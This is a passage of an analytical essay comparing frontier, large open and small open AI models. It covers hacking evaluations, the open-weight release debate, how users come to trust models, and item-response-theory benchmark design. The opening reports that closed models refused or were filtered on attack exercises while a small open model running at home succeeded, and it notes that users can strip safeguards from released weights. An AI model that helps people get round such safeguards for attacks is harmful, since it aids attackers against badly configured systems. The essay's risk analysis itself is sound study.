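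Six exercises are too few to rank the models. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only two, but that surely doesn't make it half as good as a small open model. The tasks were also short, and METR's data imply that models of different ability perform almost equally well on 15-minute tasks. We can conclude that at least one small open model can carry out simple attacks on badly configured systems, but we can't tell how it would do on a 20-hour attack.

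The strongest closed models in raesene's test scored zero because OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on every exercise and Claude Fable 5 refused them all. For someone without special access to those systems, a free model running at home was the more useful hacking tool, even though it is far less capable. A model's danger in practice depends on both its ability and what it will do for the user.

### Mistakes in both directions

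People who believe that open models have caught up are likely to think restricting closed ones is pointless. The security newsletter writer Tom Uren argued along these lines in June 2026 in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writing that freely available models had "closed the gap" with frontier models. If that were true, Anthropic would have protected nobody by limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

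But a lag of four to seven months gives those organisations time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool, and they seem to have used that time. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 level. Some of that rise may be due to extra spending on the search rather than the new model's ability, but either way the organisations were finding flaws that attackers could otherwise have used later.

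The belief that open models nearly match frontier systems also makes open release look more dangerous than it is. Someone who judged Kimi K3 by its Arena ranks would have expected its release to give criminals the hacking ability of the best American systems. In the joint test, those systems achieved code execution on about half the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

Other people make the opposite mistake and dismiss small open models as toys. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a single graphics card trail the frontier by at most a year in general ability. If the same is true of hacking, a home computer could run a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. It may take longer, because open models lag further on long attacks. The date is also uncertain because there is little evidence on how well small models can hack. But a developer or government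 that waits for small models to seem impressive in conversation will probably react too late.

The chain calculation shows why the change could come suddenly. A small model that improves from 90% to 96% per step makes six fewer mistakes in every hundred steps, which a casual user might not notice, but its chance of finishing a 32-step task rises from 3% to 27%. Small models are also harder to police. A cloud company could cut off a customer who uses a large open model on its servers to attack others, but nobody can cut off someone running a small model on a graphics card at home.

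The two mistakes differ in how easily people can correct them. A company that restricts a closed model too tightly can loosen the rules later. AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and share copies that the developer can't recall. This is a good reason to test a model before release, but it doesn't show that every release is a bad idea.

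### The case for open release

Open-weight models have benefits that closed ones can't easily match. AISI, which spends much of its time studying the risks, lists several. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that a company will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

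Defenders can benefit from freely downloadable models too. When the AI platform Hugging Face sought help investigating a security breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Safeguards that block attackers' requests will often block defenders too, because they ask similar questions. GLM's developer, Z.ai, also offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. The company acknowledged that it can't control what people do with GLM-5.3 once the weights are public.

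Critics reply that the developers of open models could do more to prevent misuse. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Users can remove refusals, but better ones would at least stop people who don't know how.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued that the danger from open models is manageable. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, because a leak would have accelerated existing problems rather than created a new kind of disaster. He also points out that a working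 attack is only one step towards harm. Someone who can exploit a browser flaw, for example, still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes that software companies now face. His original evidence, a quiet month, was also weaker than it sounded, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims may take months to discover a break-in. Epoch's index also puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier in October, so it may not have fully matched the April version of Mythos Preview. If it didn't, the quiet month is even weaker evidence of what would have happened had Mythos leaked.

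## How easy successes shape users' trust

Someone who has had fifty good answers from a small open model may wonder whether to trust it with something harder, such as checking a contract. Those answers are evidence of ability, but if the requests were easy, they are very weak evidence that the model can check a contract well.

### What fifty good answers reveal

The two models from the earlier examples are 460 points apart. On a very easy request, the stronger one succeeds 99.9% of the time and the weaker one 98.6%. The stronger model has a 95% chance of getting fifty such requests right in a row, and the weaker one has a 50% chance, so a user of the weaker model could easily see the same perfect record as a user of the stronger one. Yet the stronger model succeeds almost four times as often as the weaker one on the midway item, and more than twelve times as often on the hard item.

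Suppose a user has one of these two models, thinks each is equally likely, and checks every answer. The table shows how confident the user should be that it is the stronger model after seeing different results.

| What the user sees | Chance that it is the stronger model |
|---|---|
| One success on a very easy request | 50.3% |
| Fifty successes on very easy requests | 66% |
| One success on a midway request | 79% |
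| One success on a hard request | 93% |
| One failure on a hard request | 48% |
| One failure on a midway request | 21% |
| One failure on a very easy request | 7% |

One success on a moderately hard request is about as much evidence of a model's capability as a hundred successes on very easy ones. A failure on a very easy request, though, should worry the user far more than a failure on a hard one. If the user notices only 40% of errors, fifty apparently good answers to very easy requests raise the chance that the model is a frontier system rather than a small open one from 50% to only 56%.

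### How people extend what they have seen

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a language model answer one question affects people's expectations of how it will answer another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

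For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A language model trained to predict when they would gave, on average, a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect people's opinion of the answering model's ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to. This roughly matches how people should behave according to the table. It also counts against the simplest account of over-trust, in which every easy success makes people more confident about hard tasks.

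People can still be too confident from the start. Vafa and colleagues predicted how people would expect models to perform, then compared those expectations with the results of eight models, from small open ones with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations matched GPT-4's results best. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for a very cautious user, GPT-4 scored lowest at 37.9%, and the small open model Alpaca 7B scored highest at 39.2%. That difference is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The low scores of all eight models matter more, because with this weighting they imply that people would have given each model about a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong.

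Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use item response theory to explain how people judge an AI system. In their account, people judge it as they would a pupil, and so learn most when it succeeds at a hard task or fails an easy one. This reasoning is sound, but people base difficulty on what is hard for humans, which may not be hard for the AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) scored 82%, and its success on a problem was almost unrelated to how many people failed it. The 911 participants who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard.

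In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when it appeared as a neutral "black box". In this experiment, the AI's success on hard problems led people to trust it too much on easy ones, which is the reverse of the chat user's mistake.

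Both studies used models that are long out of date, but people's reasoning may have changed less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten diagrams that an AI tool had tried to draw. One, three or five of the diagrams contained errors, and these were either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

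The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This gives little support to the idea that easy failures damage trust more than hard ones. People also reacted weakly to the error rate. Anyone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen should have bid about 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. However, participants had to write their own prompts, so some of their caution may have come from doubts about their own ability.

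### Models that answer when they should decline

If a model declined questions it couldn't answer, users would learn its limits without having to catch its mistakes. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models do this. They asked 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 questions of varying difficulty, each worded 15 ways. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which included refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

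By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared, and plausible wrong answers had replaced much of it. Avoidance also rarely increased much as questions got harder. Human checking didn't make up for this, because people often missed the errors.

The models also got easy questions wrong. Most of the progress between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was on questions of medium or high difficulty, and none of the Llama models reached 60% on the easiest questions in any of the five subjects. A user could see a model add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then fail to add 3,913 and 92.

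These models had neither today's reasoning training nor tools such as calculators, so their error rates are now only of historical interest. In a later online document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues listed dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the large open model Llama 3.1 405B. Because they picked the examples by hand, the list shows that such failures still happened but not how often.

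The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading systems as "jagged" because they do well on difficult benchmarks but still fail some basic tasks. Small open models are still prone to making up facts, as the Qwen3.5 27B results showed.

### Trusting a small model too much

The danger is greatest when someone uses a familiar model for a new kind of work. In one task from the *Nature* study, the model must list the drugs prescribed to a patient from a medical record that also names drugs the patient must not take. The record mentions a severe allergy to aspirin, so a model that put aspirin on the list could cause serious harm, even though the task looks like the tidying-up a chatbot does every day.

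Unattended work has a different risk, because nobody reads each answer. Suppose the weaker model in the example sorts 1,000 e-mails overnight. If the e-mails are all very easy, it makes about 14 mistakes and the stronger model makes one. If they are as hard as the moderate item, it makes about 430 and the stronger model makes 50. A user who had seen only the fifty good answers would have no warning that the weaker model could make so many more mistakes.

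Some evidence suggests that users' trust in an AI carries over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on three unrelated tasks in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. For every ten percentage points of extra confidence in the AI at the end of one task, people began the next with about three points more.

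Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict, because if a model has some general ability, its success at one task is a reason to expect more of it at another. But after each result, their participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as they should have, even though they were shown the right answer every time. Someone who uses a model for legal or medical questions seldom gets such clear feedback, so their trust would probably take longer to adjust, though the experiment didn't test either kind of work.

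People's expectations of a model also affect how they judge it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six closed models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Some saw an accurate description of their model, while others were told it was a better or worse one. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

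People with stronger models produced better work, whatever they had been told. But the quality of the work didn't predict whether their opinion of the model rose or fell. That depended much more on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. GPT-5's quality scores were noisy and agreed only modestly with human ratings, so they may have missed a weak link between quality and opinion. But they did detect the difference between strong and weak models.

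The study included no open-weight models, but its result suggests another reason why small ones make a good impression. People probably expect little of a free program on their own computer and a lot of a famous commercial system, so if both write an equally good letter, the small model's is a pleasant surprise.

Users become more careful as tasks get harder. In a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 48% of participants believed all the AI's results on simple problems were correct, but only 5% believed this for complex ones. The percentages imply only 22 or 23 participants and don't show whether they doubted the answers that were actually wrong.

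### Trusting a frontier system too little

People who know only weak models can make the opposite mistake. Out of ten midway tasks, the weaker model in the example would solve about two and the stronger one about eight. Someone who watched the weaker model fail eight times could reasonably decide that AI is no good for such work, and so would have no reason to try a better system.

Most chatbot users probably know mainly the free versions, although some have paid accounts at work. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reported that 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites bank card data that put the figure at about 2%, along with a Pew survey in which 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot. These figures cover only what people pay for, so they don't show that free users underestimate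 the best systems.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It followed beginners as they attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those who had them became less convinced that they did help. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong. In this case, people without the models thought more highly of them, and using the models on hard tasks lowered users' opinion.

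There is better evidence that one strange mistake can put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some parents saw answers close to the subject, and others saw answers further from it. If the question was which car seat to buy, a close answer might explain where to install one, while a distant answer might discuss baby food. A separate set of parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those shown the close answers asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those shown the distant ones. Few in either group went on to use it (3.3% and 1.3%).

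It is therefore plausible that people trust frontier systems too little, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people carry trust from one task to another.

### When a small model deserves the trust

Casual users may only ever need easy answers. If someone's requests are all very easy and a small model handles 98.6% of them, they have good reason to trust it for that purpose, even though it would fail at a research problem.

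The cost of a better model can then be hard to justify. Most US subscribers pay $20 a month, according to Illingworth. For someone who sends 100 very easy requests a month, the stronger model in the example would prevent 1.3 failures, at about $15 per failure prevented. For the light chat user described earlier, who also sends a few harder requests, it would prevent 2.8, at about $7 each. That may be poor value for someone who already owns a suitable graphics card and can easily spot and fix the failures. Some people will choose a model that runs at home simply because it keeps private letters and records off a company's servers.

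A long record of success is good evidence about more requests of the same kind, and users can rely on it without knowing what makes a request difficult. Fifty successes out of fifty make a failure rate above 6% unlikely, and 300 out of 300 make one above 1% unlikely. The record is no longer a good guide when the requests change. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares this to the high jump. If an athlete's limit is two metres, we can predict that they will fail at three. A user who has seen only easy successes doesn't know the model's limit, just as someone who has only watched the athlete clear a low bar doesn't know how high they can jump.

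### A private test

The simplest way to find a model's limit is to save the requests it gets wrong. Even for the light chat user, moderate requests are only 2% of the total but about 27% of the weaker model's failures. A collection of failures is therefore much harder than ordinary use and separates the models much better.

About 40% of those failures would still be slips on very easy requests that the model would normally get right. To remove most of them, the user can run each saved request five more times and drop any that the model now solves every time. On new attempts at the remaining requests, the stronger model would lead by about 26 percentage points, compared with 2.8 in ordinary use. In 100 new attempts, five at each of twenty such requests, the stronger model would succeed about 97 times and the weaker one about 71.

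The programmer from the earlier example would collect twenty suitable requests after sending about 60. The light chat user would need to send about 1,500, which is a sign that the small model suits them. They could save time by borrowing tasks that a friend's model has failed. However, a fair test includes failures from both models, because a set made only from one model's failures is unfair to that model and leaves out anything that only the other gets wrong.

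The test works only if the user can tell whether an answer is right. Good choices include a program that runs or doesn't, a sum with a known total, and questions about a document the user knows well. Keeping the questions off public websites also helps, since they could otherwise end up in a future model's training data.

Users should retest a model on examples of any new kind of work before giving it that work. Good average performance is a poor guide, because *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still have weak spots that users can't easily predict. Users should also retest when the version or settings change, such as when reasoning is turned off.

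A small private test can rule a model out more reliably than it can show that the model is safe. If a model answers ten out of ten legal questions correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. That result may be good enough when a lawyer reads every answer, but it is not nearly enough for a model that works unattended.

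## Building tests that tell the tiers apart

A benchmark designer has much the same aim as the user who saves a model's failures, but must compare many models at once. Before paying to run the full test, the designer can use item response theory to estimate how precisely a set of items will measure each model.

### How many items a test needs

A model would get a slightly different ability estimate from another test of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of the error in such an estimate. For independent items it is approximately

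standard error = 1 / √(sum of the items' information),

where each item's information is a²P(1 − P), as before. The result is in units of θ, and one unit is 174 points on CAISI's scale.

For the two models 460 points apart, an item midway between them with a equal to 1 gives information of 0.166 for each model, because one succeeds 79% of the time and the other 21%. A hundred such items give a total of 16.6, so each model's estimate has a standard error of 0.245 units, or about 43 points. The estimated gap then has a standard error of about 60 points, so a gap of 460 would be unmistakable.

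With 100 items that the stronger model solves 99.9% of the time, the standard errors are about 550 points for the stronger model and 150 for the weaker one. The uncertainty in the gap is about 570 points, which is larger than the gap. Matching the precision of 100 midway items would take about 8,900 of these. The formula is only a rough guide at this extreme, because the stronger model would solve all 100 items about nine times in ten, and a perfect score sets no upper limit on its ability.

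A test needs items at two difficulty levels to separate three tiers. Suppose the two models are a frontier system and a large open model, and a small open model is another 460 points below the large one. The table shows each model's standard error on four possible 100-item tests.

| The 100 items | Frontier system | Large open model | Small open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solved 99.9% of the time by the frontier system | 550 | 150 | 47 |
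| All midway between the frontier system and the large open model | 43 | 43 | 129 |
| All midway between the two open models | 129 | 43 | 43 |
| Half of each midway kind | 57 | 43 | 57 |

The first-row items measure the small model well, since it solves them only 83% of the time, but they are useless for measuring the frontier system. A test split evenly between the two intermediate kinds of item measures all three models reasonably well.

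### Choosing and calibrating the items

Candidate items can come from users' requests, exams or paid work, but designers can't tell by eye which ones will separate the tiers. Even answer length is an unreliable guide to difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that longer answers correlated with harder items on the competition problems in MATH (0.56) but with easier items on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro (−0.28).

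The designer therefore has to run the candidate items on models from every tier, with the same instructions, tools and limits. Several runs per item are better than one, because a model that solves an item in three of six runs has an ability close to the item's difficulty, which a single run can't show. The designer then estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination, and keeps the sharply discriminating items whose difficulty lies between two tiers.

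Repeated runs can't make up for a small panel of models. Takayama and Shimizu simulated calibration with 25 to 1,000 models and found that, from about 100 models upwards, the errors in difficulty and discrimination fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving them takes four times as many models. Large panels are especially hard to assemble at the top of the scale, because only a few companies make frontier systems. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that chance also inflates discrimination estimates from small panels, so a careful designer checks the chosen items on models that weren't used to choose them.

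Researchers can learn more from each model if they record the probability it gives to the correct option, not just whether it answered correctly. Takayama and Shimizu's simulations started with 100 models without these probabilities. Adding 50 models with them improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 without them. But the method helps least with frontier systems, where calibration is hardest, because some companies don't reveal these probabilities and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability to record.

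A question's discrimination can also change as models improve. Takayama and Shimizu fitted the two-parameter model to the results of about 6,500 models, most of them open, on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 questions had zero discrimination, compared with 5 of 193 in government and politics. The mathematics questions were hard for those models, many of which are now old, so some of these questions might separate today's small models well.

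Finally, the designer keeps some items private. If a model does much better on public items than on private ones of the same difficulty, the public ones have probably leaked into its training data. The private set has to be fairly large for this check to work. With 100 items in each set and scores near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of 14 points. Private items are easier to protect when testing open-weight models, because testers can run them on their own computers. Testing a closed system usually means sending every private question to the company's servers.

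### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Only differences between ability and difficulty matter in these models, so each new test has its own zero point. Anchor items, which appear in both the old test and the new one, connect the two scales. If an anchor has a difficulty of 900 on the old scale and 400 on the new one, adding 500 to every new score puts the tests on the same scale. With the two-parameter model, the designer also has to match the size of the units. Each difficulty estimate is imprecise, so a test needs many anchors. If the shift estimated from one anchor is typically off by 80 points, the average from 20 anchors is off by about 18.

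Anchors work only if they are presented and scored the same way in both tests. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that had answered MMLU on two public leaderboards and found that ability estimates were systematically higher with one leaderboard's data than with the other's. Much of the difference arose because one leaderboard recorded probabilities and the other recorded only right and wrong answers. Someone who compared a small model from the leaderboard with lower estimates to a frontier system from the one with higher estimates would have overestimated the gap.

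Benchmarks can also be placed on a common scale by using models that have scores on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, although only 1,324 scores were available, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The researchers excluded models with three or fewer scores. They also fixed the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero and its slope at one, so that the scale would not shift when they added data.

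The joined scale is least reliable at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them fall on the flat part of the curve, and the researchers think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on the programming test SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

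Even so, the scale separates the tiers quite well. Epoch AI's index uses this method and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These were some of its scores on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Tier | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | frontier system | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Kimi K3 | large open model | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | small open model | 145.0 | 142.1–148.1 |
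| Gemma 4 31B | small open model | 142.4 | 139.1–144.2 |
| o3-mini | frontier system of January 2025 | 141.5 | 138.6–142.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | small open model of March 2025 | 130.8 | 124.5–133.1 |

Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini, which had identical Arena ratings in the opening example, are almost 11 points apart here, about half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The difference between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 is probably real even though their intervals overlap slightly, because it is about two standard errors if their errors are independent.

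### Hard requests from real users

Exam questions leave out most of what people ask chatbots. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, June 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a harder test built from ordinary users' prompts. The team started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, longer conversations and languages other than English, which left 75,000. Language models scored these on the seven criteria described earlier. The team then dropped low-scoring prompts and topics and sampled 500 from the rest.

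GPT-4 Turbo judges each of the tested model's answers against one from an early version of GPT-4, then repeats the comparison with the order of the answers swapped. Testing a model cost about $25.

The team also proposed measuring how well a benchmark tells models apart by its *separability*, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, while MT-Bench, an older chat test, separated 22.6%.

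Much of that advantage comes from the test's size. Arena-Hard produces 1,000 judgements per model and MT-Bench 160, a difference that would by itself narrow the intervals by a factor of 2.5. The reported factor was three. AlpacaEval, another chat test, has 800 prompts and separated 83.2% of model pairs. A smaller experiment provides better evidence for choosing hard prompts. Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score from zero to seven, and GPT-4's win rate against the large open model Llama 2 70B rose with the score. Two other pairs of models showed a similar trend.

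High separability doesn't guarantee that a test ranks models by ability, because a consistent difference in style also separates them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page gives average scores from 0 to 1 for 72 models. The small closed model GPT-4o mini scored 0.64, above the large open model Llama 3.1 405B at 0.61. Arena's style adjustment lowered GPT-4o mini and raised Llama, so the AI judge may have rewarded presentation too. The small open model Gemma 2 27B scored 0.55, well below OpenAI's o1-mini at 0.79 but almost level with Claude 3 Opus, a frontier system released four months earlier.

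### Tests that adapt to the model

A fixed test wastes many of its questions, because those that suit a small model are too easy for a frontier system. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the previous answers. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) re-estimated a model's ability after every answer and gave it the remaining question that would be most informative at that ability level. Questions usually got harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

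They calibrated the items with results from 102 models and tried the method on six others at successive stages of training. To check whether the method measured something real, they used results on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that tests similar skills. The table shows how many places the predictions were off on average.

| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
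| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Random items, ability from item response theory | 14.1 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, ability from item response theory | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

With ten items, better scoring reduced the ranking error by about six places, and better item selection reduced it by another four. With 500 items, adaptive selection made almost no difference to the predictions, though it made the results steadier from one stage of training to the next. An adaptive test can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. In one example, that took about 20 items early in a model's training and more than 80 midway through.

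The six models had between 2.8 and 65 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's frontier systems. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so a new model that is better than the whole panel soon reaches items that the test can't rank by difficulty. Designers therefore have to recalibrate the top of the scale whenever stronger frontier models appear.

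### How hard items mislead

Test designers often look for hard questions by keeping the ones models get wrong, but this also keeps questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have a wrong key and a good model solves 95% of the rest. The model fails about 5% of all candidates because they are hard and is marked wrong on another 5% because the key is wrong. If the designer keeps only these questions, about half of the new test will have wrong keys.

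Errors in answer keys are a practical problem. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions written by experts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. If a whole test had that share of errors, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84%. For a model that scored 80%, errors in the key would account for most of the lost marks.

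On multiple-choice questions, a wrong answer key often produces negative discrimination, meaning that stronger models score worse. Suppose the key to a midway question with four options marks a wrong one as correct. The stronger model knows the true answer 79% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the marked option about 5% of the time. The weaker model guesses far more often and picks it about 20% of the time. On a free-answer question with a wrong key, both models would almost always be marked wrong, and the question would just look extremely hard. The physics questions in the review were free-answer, so a search for negative discrimination might have missed their errors.

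Many researchers fit models that allow only positive discrimination, so a faulty item gets a value near zero. Hofmann and colleagues found that their adaptive test almost never chose such items. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled ones, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the same kind of analysis to find likely labelling errors and ambiguous questions for people to check.

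Selecting test questions because one company's models fail them puts that company at a disadvantage. The same bias can distort the gap between tiers, since a test limited to questions that frontier systems fail leaves out everything that only small models get wrong. Selecting questions with a panel of models from several developers and all three tiers reduces the problem.

Guessing makes a test less precise. If the 100 midway items had four options each, the standard error would rise from 43 points to about 51 for the stronger model and 69 for the weaker one. The loss is much greater on very hard items. When a model knows the answer only 1% of the time, a four-option question carries about one thirty-fourth as much information as the same question without options.

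Token limits can make a capable model look weak, because hard questions need the longest reasoning and some answers get cut off. On the benchmark *GIM* (2026), GPT-5.4 returned no usable answer 2.3% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, enough to put its raw average below that of the next setting down. Treating those attempts as missing restored the expected order. Excluding them is fair if the test setup caused the failures. But a model may also run out of tokens because it can't solve the problem, and then leaving out the attempt overstates its ability. For someone running a small model at home with a low token limit, a missing answer is a failure either way.

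Leaked questions distort scores on hard tests more than on easy ones. If a model has memorised 10% of the answers on a test where it would otherwise score 10%, its score nearly doubles to 19%. On a test where it would otherwise score 99%, the same leak raises its score by 0.1 percentage points.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the idea that easy questions can't separate good models. Its questions are easy for people, yet they revealed large differences between leading systems. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

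The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with the same logic but different details. At least one model from a small panel had to fail a question at least once, and at least three of four people had to solve the original. The researchers then audited the 251 families that passed these steps and threw out 115, almost half, for problems such as ambiguity, wrong answer keys or variants that changed the task. That share fits the calculation about selecting for failure, although not all of the faults were wrong answer keys.

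Each model attempted every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues used the results to calculate the usual success rate and a much stricter score, the chance that a model gets all 16 of 16 attempts right, four on each prompt in a family.

| Model | Single attempt (%) | All 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
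| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the strict score. The study tested only closed models, 29 in all, so it provides no direct evidence about small open models. The cheaper closed models at the bottom of the table are the closest substitute.

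These results are compatible with the item curves. To have an even chance of 16 successes in a row, a model has to succeed about 95.8% of the time on each attempt. Under the Rasch model, that is like making the item 540 points harder, which moves an easy item back into the range where it separates strong models. For the two models 460 points apart, the effect would be:

| Item | Gap on one attempt (points) | Stronger model gets all 16 (%) | Weaker model gets all 16 (%) | Gap on all 16 (points) |
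|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 1.3 | 98.4 | 79.9 | 18.5 |
| Easy | 11 | 85.1 | 11.8 | 73.3 |
| Moderate | 38 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Midway | 58 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The extra evidence comes from the repeated attempts, since 16 attempts at an easy item carry up to 16 times as much information as one. The strict score makes the difference easier to see but discards information, because it treats 15 successes out of 16 the same as none. Whether it helps depends on the models being compared. If their errors are independent, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from about 4.3 standard errors on single attempts to 6.6 on the strict score, while the gap between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite shrinks from 5.3 to 4.5. A designer who wants to separate small models from frontier systems may therefore do just as well with the ordinary success rate.

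The table also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to fail, which makes its results more extreme than the real ones. If Opus 5.5 had a 91.2% chance on every attempt, it would get all 16 right only 23% of the time. Its actual rate was 63%, because its failures are concentrated on particular prompts. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from prompts with mixed results. In one family, 15 of the 18 main models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few failures. So some of the apparent unreliability on easy questions comes from items that are easy for people but hard for AI.

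The questions were also harder for slightly older models. On single attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 60.0% right and GPT-5.5 got 84.5%, although both were on the panel the researchers used to choose the questions, which lowers their scores. Current small open models may well find many of the questions moderately hard too. If so, a user could see the gap without repeating a question, but only by asking questions of this kind. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects, and most everyday requests don't include an image.

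The choice of panel may have affected the ranking. The final panel had three Google models, three Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, and OpenAI's models took four of the top six places. Most of the 18 main models came out after question collection ended, which limits any such bias but doesn't remove it if new models share their predecessors' weaknesses.

People also make mistakes on these questions. One person working alone, without tools, solved 90.8% of the original questions, slightly below Opus 5.5's score on the whole test. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, a person would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone to repeat the questions, so their study can't show whether people would do better than the models on the strict score.

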